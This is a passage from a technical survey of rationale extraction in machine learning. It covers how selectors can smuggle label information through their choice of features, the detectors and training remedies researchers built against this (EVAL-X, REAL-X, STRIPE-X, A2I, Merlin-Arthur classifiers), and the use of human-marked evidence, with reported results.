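In control-flow encoding (termed "marginal" in the paper), the selector keeps the inputs that determine the label but drops the input that made them relevant, as in the example of the scans and the troponin test.

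The three kinds differ in how easily a reader would notice them. Height and hair colour are obviously odd reasons for diagnosing pneumonia. "Terrible" looks like a good reason for a negative verdict unless the reader checks the sentence it came from. The heart scan is good evidence, and nothing about it suggests that a blood result is missing. People judging plausibility are therefore most likely to catch position-based codes and may rate the other two highly.

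A Trojan explanation, by contrast, depends on what a reader expects, so it does not always match this definition. A rationale consisting of "Posting", one of the words LIME found in the newsgroup data, would puzzle a reader, but it need not be encoding, because the word predicts the label in the data whether or not a selector chooses it.

The definition concerns the relation between rationales and labels, so it does not show whether or how a particular predictor uses the extra information. Applying it to a trained model also requires an estimate of how well the kept words predict the label by themselves. A jointly trained predictor gives a poor estimate, because it has learned how the words relate to the label only from texts where the selector kept them.

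## Detecting and preventing label passing

A separate classifier can estimate how well the selected words predict the label on their own, but only if it has not learned the selector's code during training.

Neither a classifier trained on full texts nor one trained on the selector's rationales works for detecting label passing. The first may respond arbitrarily to fragments, and the second can learn the code the selector uses to pass the label. Jethani and colleagues criticize ROAR, a 2019 test that retrains a classifier on masked inputs, because the retrained classifier can also learn the code.

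Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores depend on a classifier's response to fragments, which makes them easy to inflate. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They trained a detector to distinguish whole film reviews, rationales, and reviews with the rationale removed. Their program returned the original classifier's output for whole reviews, complete confidence in the predicted label for rationales, and no confidence in that label for the remaining text. This raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based rationales from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the rationales or the F1 on whole reviews. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored with the original classifier.

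### EVAL-X and REAL-X: training on random masks

Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X, a classifier trained on randomly masked inputs. For each training example, the program keeps every feature with probability 0.5, whatever the input contains. It then trains the classifier q to

maximize E[log q(y | m(x, r))], with r a random mask,

where m(x, r) is the input with a mask token in place of each dropped feature. A random mask carries no information about the label, so the classifier cannot learn a code from it. A perfectly trained EVAL-X gives the true probability of the label for any set of features, based only on their values. In the earlier example of the word "disappointed", it would put the chance of a negative review at 60%, not 93%.

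The test compares the accuracy of a model's own predictor with that of EVAL-X on the same selections. A much lower accuracy for EVAL-X suggests that the model's predictor relied on a code.

REAL-X uses the same idea to prevent codes. Its predictor p trains only on random masks, while its selector looks for a small set of features from which p can predict the label:

predictor: maximize E[log p(y | m(x, r))], with r a random mask,

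selector: maximize E[log p(y | m(x, s)) − λ|s|], with s drawn from the selector.

The predictor never trains on the selector's masks, so it cannot adapt to them. Training the predictor to completion before starting on the selector gives similar results. For comparison, Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X, which uses the same gradient estimator (REBAR) and length penalty but trains its predictor on the selector's masks. The table gives percent accuracy on handwritten digits, including the earlier result for L2X.

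| Model | Own predictor | EVAL-X on the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

REAL-X selected pixels along the whole digit or in regions that distinguish one digit from another, and most of its accuracy survived the test.

A drop under EVAL-X can occur without a code. INVASE tended to keep much the same pixels for every digit. A selector that always keeps the same pixels passes no code, so part of INVASE's drop probably reflects errors by EVAL-X, which must handle every possible mask. REAL-X also dropped by 7 points, even though its predictor and EVAL-X have the same training objective and should in theory agree. Its selector may have found pixels that suit its own predictor's particular mistakes.

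Another difficulty is that EVAL-X has to evaluate short rationales without having trained on anything like them. A random mask keeps about half of the input, and the chance that it keeps ten or fewer tokens of a 100-token text is below one in ten quadrillion. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate classifiers trained on each subset of features and got similar evaluations, but this check is practical only when there are few features.

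Another test used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. The selectors chose squares of 16 by 16 pixels. A classifier using the full images was 78.0% accurate. L2X's predictor reached 75.0% and BASE-X's 74.3%, but EVAL-X reached only 54.0% and 51.7% on their selections, close to guessing. EVAL-X was more accurate on REAL-X's selections, which followed the margins of the heart that doctors use for this diagnosis.

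Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis, with ties allowed. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. This ranking helps to test for a code as well as measuring plausibility, which is all such rankings normally measure, because the radiologists did not know any code and had to rely on what the selected squares showed.

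REAL-X also did well on the three artificial datasets with a control-flow feature, selecting that feature every time. However, up to 10.7% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with at most 1.6% for BASE-X.

### Choosing words that satisfy EVAL-X

Hsia and colleagues found two ways to get a good EVAL-X score with rationales that merely encode a prediction. In both, a BERT classifier first reads the whole film review and predicts its label with 92.5% accuracy. A program then picks words to match that prediction, without using information about how the classifier reached it.

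The simpler method counts how often each word occurs in the training reviews of each class. It then keeps the words in the review that are most typical of the predicted class compared with the other class.

| Words kept | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVAL-X accuracy (%) | 61.5 | 77.6 | 83.7 | 89.4 | 91.7 | 92.4 |

Hsia and colleagues count a drop of more than 10% as detection, so the code goes undetected at ten words or more. EVAL-X cannot flag these words, because they do predict the label. But the program would have picked equally convincing words for the opposite prediction, as in the counterexample by Zheng and colleagues.

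The other method uses EVAL-X to find words that make it output the desired label, whatever the words mean. With access to EVAL-X, one word is enough to get the desired label every time. To test the method without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four copies of EVAL-X with different random seeds and chose words by the copies' majority vote. EVAL-X's accuracy on these choices was 84.0% with one word, 80.0% with ten and 91.0% with a hundred. Anyone with the training data can build such copies, so keeping EVAL-X's weights secret offers little protection.

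### STRIPE-X: charging for information in the choice

Puli and colleagues proved what EVAL-X can and cannot detect. They measure its score in log-probabilities:

EVAL-X = E[log P(y | x_v = a)],

where x_v = a means that the selected positions v hold the values a. The average covers the rationales that the selector produces and their true labels. Higher scores are better, and zero would mean complete certainty about the right label every time.

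The proof shows that a selector with the highest possible score cannot be encoding. Its selected values must predict the label as well as the whole input does, so the choice of positions can add no further information about the label. Puli and colleagues call this property weak detection. Strong detection requires every non-encoding selector to score higher than every encoding one, and EVAL-X does not meet this requirement.

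The failure matters when a limit on length puts the highest score out of reach. In the three-bit example, where c decides whether the label follows a or b, the highest possible score is −0.33. It requires keeping c together with the relevant bit. The encoding selector keeps only the relevant bit. Given that bit alone, EVAL-X assigns a probability of 0.7 to the matching label, which is correct 90% of the time, so the score is

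0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 = −0.44.

The score is −0.61 for a selector that always keeps a and −0.69 for one that always keeps c. Neither selector encodes the label, but the encoding selector scores higher than both. Comparing accuracies would not expose the encoding either, because EVAL-X picks the label that matches the kept bit and is right 90% of the time, exactly as often as a predictor that uses the code.

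REAL-X has the same weakness because its selector maximizes nearly the same quantity. Puli and colleagues tested it on images made of four patches, where the colour of one patch determines whether the label comes from the top or bottom animal picture. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it used the colour to choose the relevant animal but left the colour out of the rationale for every image in the dataset. It did the same on at least 80% of inputs in a simulation similar to the three-bit example. REAL-X's predictor cannot use such a code because it was trained on random masks, but the rationale still omits the reason for the choice.

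To get strong detection, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − αφ, with φ = E[I(E_v; y | x_v = a)].

E_v is 1 if the selector keeps exactly the positions v, so φ is the information that the selector's choice adds about the label once the values at those positions are known. φ is zero exactly when the selector is not encoding. The weight α was 20 in all the experiments.

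In the three-bit example, a reader who knows only that a is 1 has an uncertainty of 0.61 nats about the label (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the reader also learns whether the selector kept a, the uncertainty falls to 0.33 nats half the time and rises to 0.69 the other half, for an average of 0.51. The dependence φ is the difference between 0.61 and 0.51, which is 0.10 nats. With a weight of 20, the score is about −0.44 − 2.0, or roughly −2.5.

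| What the selector keeps | EVAL-X | Dependence φ | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| a if c is 1, b if c is 0 | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.5 |
| Always a | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always c | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| c and the relevant bit | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

A non-encoding selector cannot score below −H(y), here −0.69, because at worst the words it selects carry no information about the label. A score below this threshold therefore proves encoding, provided the estimates are accurate.

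A score above the threshold does not prove that a selector is free of label passing. The theorem guarantees that some weight is large enough for any given pair of selectors, but no single weight works for all pairs. At a weight of 20, a selector with an EVAL-X score of −0.44 would stay above the threshold if its dependence were less than about 0.013 nats. Estimating φ also requires another model to predict, from the kept values with and without the label, whether the selector would keep those positions. The weight multiplies any error in this estimate by 20. The estimate is especially hard for long texts, where a selector may produce each exact mask only once.

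Puli and colleagues also analyse two scores called ROAR and FRESH. Both measure how well the label can be predicted from the inputs that the selector dropped, and the best result is that it can't be predicted from them at all. The FRESH score is different from the FRESH pipeline, whose predictor trains on the words that the selector kept. Neither score achieves even weak detection. In the three-bit example, the encoding selector drops b and c when c is 1. The label does not depend on b in that case, and c alone does not help predict it, so the dropped inputs look uninformative. For the same reason, penalizing evidence outside the rationale cannot rule out this kind of encoding.

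### Training the predictor against an attacker

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues examine codes that a selector creates in clean data. Full stops may be equally common in positive and negative reviews, but they become a clue to the label if the selector keeps them mainly in positive ones. Methods that search for misleading correlations in the original texts would miss this one because it arises only after selection.

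Their method, A2I, makes the attacker from their earlier experiment part of training. While the attacker looks for words that mislead the predictor, the predictor learns to treat those words as uninformative. For two classes, the losses are

attacker: CE(opposite label, prediction from the attacker's words),

selector and predictor: CE(true label, prediction from the selected words),

predictor only: CE([0.5, 0.5], prediction from the attacker's words).

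CE is the cross-entropy, and [0.5, 0.5] stands for an even chance of each label. Training alternates between updating the attacker and updating the other two networks.

When the attacker picks real evidence, the extra loss teaches the predictor to ignore it. Liu and colleagues calculate how far this can go. Let P₁ be the share of positive reviews that contain a positive phrase and P₂ the share of negative reviews that contain it. If the selector always picks the phrase from positive reviews and the attacker always picks it from negative ones, the predictor's confidence that it is positive settles at

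1 − P₂/(2P₁ + 2P₂).

If the phrase is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, the confidence is at least 0.75, so the predictor still classifies the phrase correctly. A phrase in 80% of positive and 10% of negative reviews would get a confidence of 0.94.

The formula also gives a confidence of 0.75 for a full stop that occurs in every review. In theory, this code is therefore still useful under the extra loss, but less so than real evidence, so training favors switching to the evidence.

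A2I lowered the attacks' success rate to around 50%, about what it would be if the predictor were guessing. Rationales also overlapped more with the words people had marked. The table gives F1 scores on beer reviews when about 10% of the words are selected.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 design | 48.8 | 63.7 | 58.7 |
| 2016 design with A2I | 57.8 | 66.6 | 62.0 |
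| FR | 50.8 | 64.2 | 60.2 |
| FR with A2I | 57.7 | 66.9 | 62.6 |

F1 also rose for both designs when they selected 20% or 30% of the words. On hotel service, it rose from 33.5 to 47.1 for the 2016 design. With BERT, A2I raised FR's F1 on appearance from 26.4 to 33.6, still far below the result with small recurrent networks. All the text experiments used a single random seed, so the size of any one gain is uncertain, but the improvement is consistent enough across datasets to be convincing.

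### Selectors with opposing goals

A2I adds an attacker to a standard model, whereas *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* builds the whole model around two competing selectors for each class. For the class "positive", one selector works on positive reviews and the other on negative ones. Both are trained to select words that a discriminator will classify as coming from a positive review.

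Suppose that the word "superb" occurs in 60% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones. The selector for positive reviews can keep it in 60% of its rationales, but its opponent can do so in at most 10%, so the word remains a good sign of a positive review. The paper proves that the opponent's best strategy is to keep each word at the rate

min(rate in the rationales from positive reviews, rate in negative reviews).

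The selector for positive reviews therefore does best with words that are much more common in positive reviews than in negative ones. The proof assumes that words occur independently within a class and that the selectors choose each word independently. Neither assumption holds for phrases such as "not good", so the paper's conclusion that its method cannot degenerate applies only to this simplified setting.

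The method can select both positive and negative evidence from a review. From a positive review of a beer's appearance, it picked "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention" as positive evidence and "really light body like water" as negative evidence, although the negative phrase describes body rather than appearance. On Amazon reviews with separate comments on pros and cons, its rationales for the correct class had an F1 of 43.6 for books and 46.4 for electronics, compared with 29.5 and 31.3 for the 2016 design. Its low F1 on beer smell may be due to the annotations, since the sentences people marked for smell often mix praise and criticism, while each selector picks out only one of the two.

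*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) drops the independence assumptions and derives a numerical guarantee. The names come from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a verifier checks claims from an untrusted prover. Arthur is the predictor. Merlin selects features to make Arthur predict the right class, and Morgana selects features to make Arthur predict the wrong one. Arthur receives the features but not the identity of the selector that chose them, and can answer "don't know".

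Their illustration uses pictures of boats and islands that all contain both sea and sky. Merlin could send a piece of sea for every boat and a piece of sky for every island. But Morgana can then send the sky from a boat picture, and Arthur will answer "island". To avoid such errors, Arthur has to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, and Merlin has to send part of the boat or island instead.

Two measurements on test data describe the result. Completeness is the share of inputs that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's features, and soundness is the share on which Morgana fails to produce a wrong class. The guarantee concerns a third quantity, the precision of the features. This is the probability that another input containing the same feature belongs to the same class, and it implies that

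average mutual information ≥ H(class) − H_b(precision),

where H_b is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability. Precision covers every input that contains the feature, including those where Merlin did not select it, so a code cannot inflate it. In the example of "disappointed", it would be 60%, and with two equally common classes the guarantee would be only about 0.03 bits.

Wäldchen and colleagues link precision to the game as follows. If the best possible Arthur, facing the strongest possible Morgana, fails on a share ε of the inputs, then Merlin's features completely determine the class on some subset containing at least 1 − ε of the data.

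The restriction to a subset is important. In a dataset described by Wäldchen and colleagues, one class has six pictures of a single fish and one picture of six fruits, while the other has six pictures of a single fruit and one picture of six fish. Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This strategy fails only on the two pictures with six objects, so ε is 1/7. Yet each individual fish and fruit appears once in each class, so its precision over the whole dataset is 0.5.

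They call this effect asymmetric feature correlation. A further theorem covers the whole dataset and players that are not optimal, but its bound depends on the strength of the effect, which is hard to calculate for complex data. The strength cannot exceed the number of possible features in an input, which is 91 for blocks of ten tokens in a 100-token text but about 1.7 × 10¹³ for arbitrary sets of ten. The theory also assumes two classes and a definite label for each input. The experiments used two small datasets, one of them the handwritten digits, so the bound's usefulness for long texts is unproven.

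An adversarial selector helps against hidden control-flow features, at least in a version of the three-bit example without noise. If Merlin sends only the relevant bit and Arthur predicts its value, Morgana can send the irrelevant bit and fool him whenever a and b differ, which is half the time. If Merlin also sends c, Arthur can recognize an irrelevant bit and reject it. The best strategy therefore includes c, which REAL-X left out under a tight limit.

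### What the remedies cost

These methods barely reduce accuracy in the experiments that allow a comparison. The table shows accuracy in percent for otherwise similar models with and without each method. The beer and hotel models selected about 10% of the words.

| Remedy | Data | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random masks (REAL-X against BASE-X) | Digits | 92.8 | 93.8 |
| Random masks (REAL-X against BASE-X) | Three artificial datasets | 71.0, 71.2, 80.6 | 70.1, 71.5, 79.6 |
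| A2I on the 2016 design | Beer appearance, smell, palate | 79.7, 82.9, 84.7 | 82.8, 86.3, 86.6 |
| A2I on FR | Hotel location, service, cleanliness | 93.5, 94.5, 96.0 | 94.0, 97.0, 95.5 |

A2I may even improve accuracy, because codes that the predictor learns in training can work badly on new reviews, but it requires training a third network. EVAL-X and STRIPE-X only evaluate a finished selector, so they require extra computation but don't reduce accuracy. The main comparisons for class-wise selection assess rationales, not predictions. A Merlin-Arthur classifier leaves some inputs unclassified because Arthur can answer "don't know". Wäldchen and colleagues point out that many tasks have no strategy with perfect completeness and soundness when selection size is limited.

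The accuracy figures also don't account for the length of the selections. Jethani and colleagues let selection size vary between methods, so a method that didn't encode the label could make up for lost accuracy by selecting more. REAL-X matched the other methods' accuracy on digits, but it needed many pixels where L2X needed one. In the three-bit example, a selector that keeps one bit allows 90% accuracy if it encodes the label and at most 70% if it doesn't. A non-encoding selector can reach 90% only by keeping a second bit.

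## Teaching the selector with evidence marked by people

The selectors described so far mostly learn from labels alone, but people can also mark which words count as evidence. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) collected such marks for *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, nine years before the first select-then-predict model. Their annotators highlighted the words in film reviews that would most strongly persuade someone to see or avoid the film. They had to mark enough phrases to make a convincing case, but did not have to mark every relevant one.

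Four people marked the same sample of reviews, and their rates ranged from 5 to 11 phrases per review. Even so, at least 75% of each person's phrases overlapped with a phrase someone else had marked. They occasionally read the same words in opposite ways. One annotator marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as praise, and another marked part of it as criticism. For three of the four, classifying and marking a review took about twice as long as only classifying it.

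Zaidan and colleagues used the marks to train an SVM. For each marked phrase, their program made a copy of the review without it, and training pushed the classifier to be less confident about the copy. For a positive review x and a copy v, the added constraint was

w · x − w · v ≥ μ,

where w holds the classifier's weights and μ is the required gap. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Marks on only half of the reviews gave 91.7%, most of the gain. But this classifier still reads the whole text, so its marks do not restrict what it can use.

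### Adding the marks to the loss

In a select-then-predict model, the marks can train the selector directly. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, replace the length penalty with a term that compares the selector's mask with the human one:

loss = CE(y, ŷ) + (λ/n) Σ CE(aₜ, pₜ), summed over the n tokens.

The first term is the usual cross-entropy between the true label y and the prediction ŷ. In the second, aₜ is 1 if people marked token t and 0 otherwise, pₜ is the selector's value for keeping it, and λ sets how much the marks count. An invented example shows the second term:

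| | The | plot | is | dreadfully | dull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Selector's value | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Cross-entropy, bits | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.15 |

The average is 0.30 bits, and "dreadfully" contributes the most, so training raises its value the most. This gradient reaches the selector without passing through the predictor, so the selector gets a useful signal even at the start of training, when the predictor has learned nothing. This early signal makes interlocking less likely.

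The alternative is a pipeline whose selector learns only from evidence that people marked. Lehman, DeYoung and colleagues (2019) built one for reports of medical trials in *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*. More than 130 such reports appear every day, according to *Evidence Inference 2.0* (2020), so short extracts are valuable. In the version that DeYoung and colleagues describe, the selector decides whether each sentence is evidence. The predictor trains on the sentences that people marked and receives the selector's choices only after training. It therefore cannot learn a code that the selector develops, although it can learn any regularity in how people chose their marks.

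### ERASER's marks and baselines

ERASER let researchers compare these approaches on seven datasets. Its evidence marks come mostly from older collections with different rules, so annotators marked phrases in film reviews but whole sentences in MultiRC. Because many of the original marks covered only some of the evidence, DeYoung and colleagues collected fuller ones for the film reviews in the test set and for parts of BoolQ and Evidence Inference, where medical doctors marked the evidence. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.62 on BoolQ and CoS-E to 0.85 on FEVER, though the FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents.

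Besides token-level F1, ERASER scores whole phrases by intersection over union (IOU), the number of tokens two phrases share divided by the number that appear in either. If people marked a ten-token phrase and the selector kept an eight-token phrase that shares seven of those tokens, the IOU is 7/11, or 0.64. ERASER counts anything above 0.5 as a match. For models that give each token a graded score, it removes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averages the drops in confidence. To measure sufficiency, it keeps only those tokens and again averages the drops.

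The table compares the 2016 design trained without human marks, the same design trained with them, and a pipeline that uses BERT for both the selector and the predictor. "Prediction" is accuracy for CoS-E and F1 for the other datasets, and "overlap" is token-level F1 against the human marks. All values are percentages.

| Dataset | Labels only: prediction | Overlap | Labels and marks: prediction | Overlap | BERT pipeline: prediction | Overlap |
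|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 92.0 | 32.2 | 91.4 | 28.5 | 86.0 | 14.5 |
| FEVER | 71.8 | 0.0 | 71.9 | 23.4 | 87.7 | 81.2 |
| MultiRC | 64.8 | 0.0 | 65.5 | 45.6 | 63.3 | 41.2 |
| CoS-E | 47.6 | 0.0 | 47.7 | 33.1 | 34.4 | 51.9 |
| e-SNLI | 90.3 | 37.9 | 91.7 | 69.2 | 73.3 | 70.1 |
| Evidence Inference | 46.1 | 0.0 | 46.1 | 0.0 | 70.8 | 46.8 |
| BoolQ | 38.0 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 0.0 | 54.4 | 13.4 |

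Training the 2016 design with human evidence marks raised its overlap with those marks from zero on three datasets, but changed prediction scores by less than 1.5 points on every dataset. The marks did not help on the two datasets with the longest texts, where DeYoung and colleagues had to replace BERT with simpler word vectors. On film reviews, token overlap fell, although the F1 for whole phrases rose from 1.2 to 12.4.

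The pipeline did best on FEVER and Evidence Inference, where evidence usually comes in whole sentences. It did poorly on film reviews, partly because it had to select sentences while people had marked phrases. On CoS-E and e-SNLI, it had the highest overlap with human marks but made the worst predictions, so a rationale that resembles human marks is not necessarily useful to the predictor.

### How many marks are enough

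Marking evidence is slow, so several methods combine many labels with few marks. Paranjape and colleagues start from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing an input X into a shorter version Z that keeps what matters for the label Y:

minimize β I(X; Z) − I(Z; Y).

The first term favours discarding information about the text, and the second favours keeping information about the label. Since neither can be computed directly, training minimizes a substitute,

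E[−log q(y | m ⊙ x)] + β Σ KL(p(mⱼ | x) ‖ r),

where q is the predictor's probability for the true label, p(mⱼ | x) is the selector's keep/drop distribution for sentence j, and r is a fixed distribution that keeps a sentence with probability π. This is the source of the fixed-rate penalty that gave Paranjape and colleagues such close control over rationale length.

The bottleneck does not prevent the selector from using a code for the label. With π at 0.2, a selector that is certain about keeping four particular sentences out of twenty incurs a penalty of 14.4 bits, whichever four it keeps, so four sentences that encode the label are penalised no more than four that contain real evidence. *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction* (Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues, 2020) points out that a selector of single tokens could satisfy the objective with the code of commas and full stops.

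For texts in which people have marked the evidence, Paranjape and colleagues replace the penalty with a loss that is high when the selector gives a marked sentence a low probability. They tested this with marks on 25% of the training examples.

| Dataset | Prediction: no marks | 25% marked | Full text | Overlap: no marks | 25% marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 84.7 | 88.8 | 89.5 | 42.7 | 63.9 |
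| MultiRC | 62.1 | 66.4 | 66.8 | 24.9 | 54.0 |
| Movie Reviews | 84.0 | 85.4 | 91.0 | 27.5 | 28.2 |
| BoolQ | 65.2 | 63.4 | 65.6 | 12.8 | 19.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 46.3 | 46.7 | 52.1 | 6.9 | 10.8 |

On FEVER and MultiRC, training with the marks nearly closed the gap with a model that reads the full text, and further marks added little. But a quarter of the training data is about 24,500 examples for FEVER, compared with 400 for the film reviews. The gain on Evidence Inference was small because a preliminary step shortened each report to one passage, and only 52% of these passages contained any marked evidence.

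Pruthi and colleagues got more from fewer marks by changing the order of the steps. The joint probability of a label y and evidence e can be factored in two ways:

select, then predict: p(e | x) p(y | e),

predict, then select: p(y | x) p(e | y, x).

They chose the second, so the classifier can learn from every labelled text and only the evidence step needs human-marked evidence. BERT first predicts the label from the whole text. A tagger that shares BERT's representations then decides whether to keep or drop each word, taking neighbouring decisions into account so that it can favour unbroken phrases. The tagger has separate weights for each class, so it is more likely to keep the word "brilliant" when the predicted label is positive than when it is negative.

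They trained on 25,000 film reviews, plus another 1,200 in which people had marked the evidence. They also trained on 10,800 news sentences labelled as propaganda or not, 5% of which had marked evidence. The table gives the token-level F1 of the selected evidence, measured against the evidence people marked.

| Method | Film reviews | Propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| Highest attention, no marks | 27.7 | 27.4 |
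| Attention trained on marks | 43.1 | 34.2 |
| Tagger alone | 42.6 | 39.1 |
| Tagger and classifier | 45.4 | 41.5 |
| The same, given the predicted label | 46.3 | 41.2 |
| The same, given the true label | 46.8 | 45.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from training on marked evidence, and using the predicted label adds little. With fewer than 100 marked film reviews, trained attention did best because it has no new weights to learn. With more than 100, the combined tagger and classifier did better. Because the label is predicted before the evidence is selected, the prediction can depend on any word in the review. The evidence therefore helps a user check the label but does not show what the classifier used. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge this, and so prefer the word "evidence" to "explanation".

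*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) also lets the classifier read the full text. It uses the same kind of combined loss as UNIREX, but in REFER the sufficiency and comprehensiveness terms can also train a separate selector. REFER estimates the gradient of these terms by using the gradient of the loss to shift the word scores slightly, then comparing which words score highest before and after the shift.

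On e-SNLI, REFER's overlap with human marks was 81.3, compared with 77.2 for the strongest version of UNIREX, and its predictions were slightly better. The paper's abstract also reports a 3% gain on CoS-E in a score that combines faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy, but in its detailed results UNIREX scores higher, 0.813 to 0.808. REFER's agreement with people barely changed as the share of marked examples rose from 0.1% to 10%, but at 50% it was about as high as with all examples marked. REFER thus needed far more marked examples than Pruthi and colleagues, who saw a benefit with roughly 100, though the tasks and measures differ.

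### Marks that do not suit the model

Human marks can also be poor rationales. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) measured the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of marks in six datasets. For the FEVER claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, the annotator left the album's title out of the marked evidence, and the model's confidence fell by 0.995 when it received only the marks. In another dataset, an annotator marked one insult in a comment and missed a second, so removing the marked one changed the model's confidence by just 0.001.

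Low scores can also come from the model, since a model that has learned the wrong rule may not respond to good evidence. In five of the six datasets, the text people marked was less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model tested, than for much simpler classifiers. A selector that copies human marks perfectly may therefore still leave out words that a strong predictor could use.

CoS-E, a dataset of common-sense questions, is an extreme case. The words people highlight in these questions often do not contain enough information to answer them. In results from Chan and colleagues, reprinted by Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, training FRESH's selector on human marks raised its overlap with those marks from 39 to 70 but lowered accuracy from 24.8% to 20.4%. Models that read the whole question reached about 64%.

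Marks can help when the full text is distracting. On MultiRC, Carton and colleagues (2021) found that an ordinary BERT classifier was 68% accurate on full texts and 74% on the marked sentences alone. This advantage disappeared when they removed about 40% of the marked tokens, but adding the same number of irrelevant tokens did much less harm. The standard token loss penalizes both errors equally. They therefore raised the penalty for missing tokens and ignored marks when the classifier predicted badly from them, among other changes. Accuracy rose by 3% on MultiRC but only 0.4% on e-SNLI.

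### Deciding first and choosing like a person

Supervision penalizes arbitrary codes. If people marked "dreadfully dull", a selector that keeps only a comma is penalized for omitting both words, even if the comma lets the predictor get the label right. But annotators usually mark words to support a verdict they already knew or had just reached. A selector that imitates them can still be a dominant selector, which decides the label first and then picks words to fit it.

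In some datasets, a selector has to infer the label to match where, or how much, people marked. The e-SNLI rules required annotators to highlight words in both sentences if the sentences contradicted each other, but only in the second if the relation was neutral. Carton and colleagues (2020) report that marks cover nearly 40% of the tokens when one sentence follows from the other and 16% when the relation is neutral. In a collection of Wikipedia comments, people marked about 35% of the words in personal attacks and less than 5% in other comments.

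The predictor can then infer the label from the pattern of the marks. This leak is probably why the BERT classifier in the 2021 paper, after training on both full and marked texts, was nearly 100% accurate on e-SNLI's marked words. It may also explain why the BERT pipeline predicted poorly on e-SNLI, since a predictor that relies on the exact pattern of human marks will make mistakes when the selector reproduces that pattern imperfectly.

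Pruthi and colleagues' tagger can extract evidence for either label, including one that the classifier did not predict. From one film review, it picked "this movie is unfunny and dreadfully boring" as negative evidence and "an enjoyable movie and a good time" as positive evidence. The first phrase is the reviewer's summary of what other critics thought. A person might mark either phrase as evidence, so plausibility does not help a reader decide which label is right.

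REFER's errors support the same conclusion. Its rationales had a token-level F1 of 0.80 against human marks when the prediction was correct and 0.70 when it was wrong. A user who judges predictions by whether the highlighted words look sensible would often get no warning of a mistake.

### Legal experts assess extracted rationales

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, examined highlights produced without human-marked evidence. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation, and it reached an F1 of 0.77. They then extracted rationales with two post-hoc methods, MaRC and ISR. MaRC, a forerunner of RTP, optimizes a mask for each text. ISR tries several ways of scoring tokens and keeps the selection that scores best on its divergence measure.

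For ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, one legal expert marked the facts that supported this outcome. A second expert saw only the extracts chosen by the first expert and by the two methods, and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to establish one. ISR's extracts met neither criterion in nine cases, and MaRC's met neither in seven.

Many extracts were unreadable. ISR selected fragments such as "agreement . 7 . on", even though the researchers had required unbroken stretches of at least five tokens. The first expert chose whole paragraphs or long passages that kept the order of events, which matters in cases about the right to a fair trial. The expert's marks totalled 3,959 tokens and MaRC's totalled 5,183, so MaRC's problem was not a lack of space.

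MaRC nevertheless had by far the best faithfulness scores. It scored 0.61 on sufficiency and 0.78 on comprehensiveness (higher is better for both), compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random selections. Language models could not reliably replace the second expert either. The best agreement on sufficiency was a kappa of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71).

Ten cases and one judge are too few to estimate failure rates precisely, and the study did not test selectors trained on human marks. Such training would probably make the selected passages more readable, but not necessarily a better account of the model's decision, because the first expert, like many earlier annotators, chose the passages knowing what the Court had decided.

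## Separating causes from correlations in the selected text

Human annotations can show a selector which sentences are about the right subject. A selector trained only on labels has to infer this from what predicts the label, and sentences about other subjects often predict it too. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* gives the example of a beer review written in a smoky bar, where the reviewer could smell only "a malty cherry whiff". The 2016 design correctly predicted the positive smell rating, but its rationale contained only text about the palate. That rationale may be faithful to the predictor, which received nothing about smell, but it is wrong about the task because a smooth mouthfeel is no reason for a good smell rating.

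Text is spuriously correlated with a label when it predicts the label without being a reason for it. The maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion scores text only by how informative it is about the label, so it does not stop a model from selecting spuriously correlated text.

### Why praise for taste predicts the smell rating

The same paper explains the link with a small model in which half of all beers come from a reputable brand. A reputable beer gets a favourable comment on its taste with probability 0.9 and, independently, one on its smell with the same probability. For other beers, both probabilities are 0.1. The smell rating agrees with the smell comment 90% of the time.

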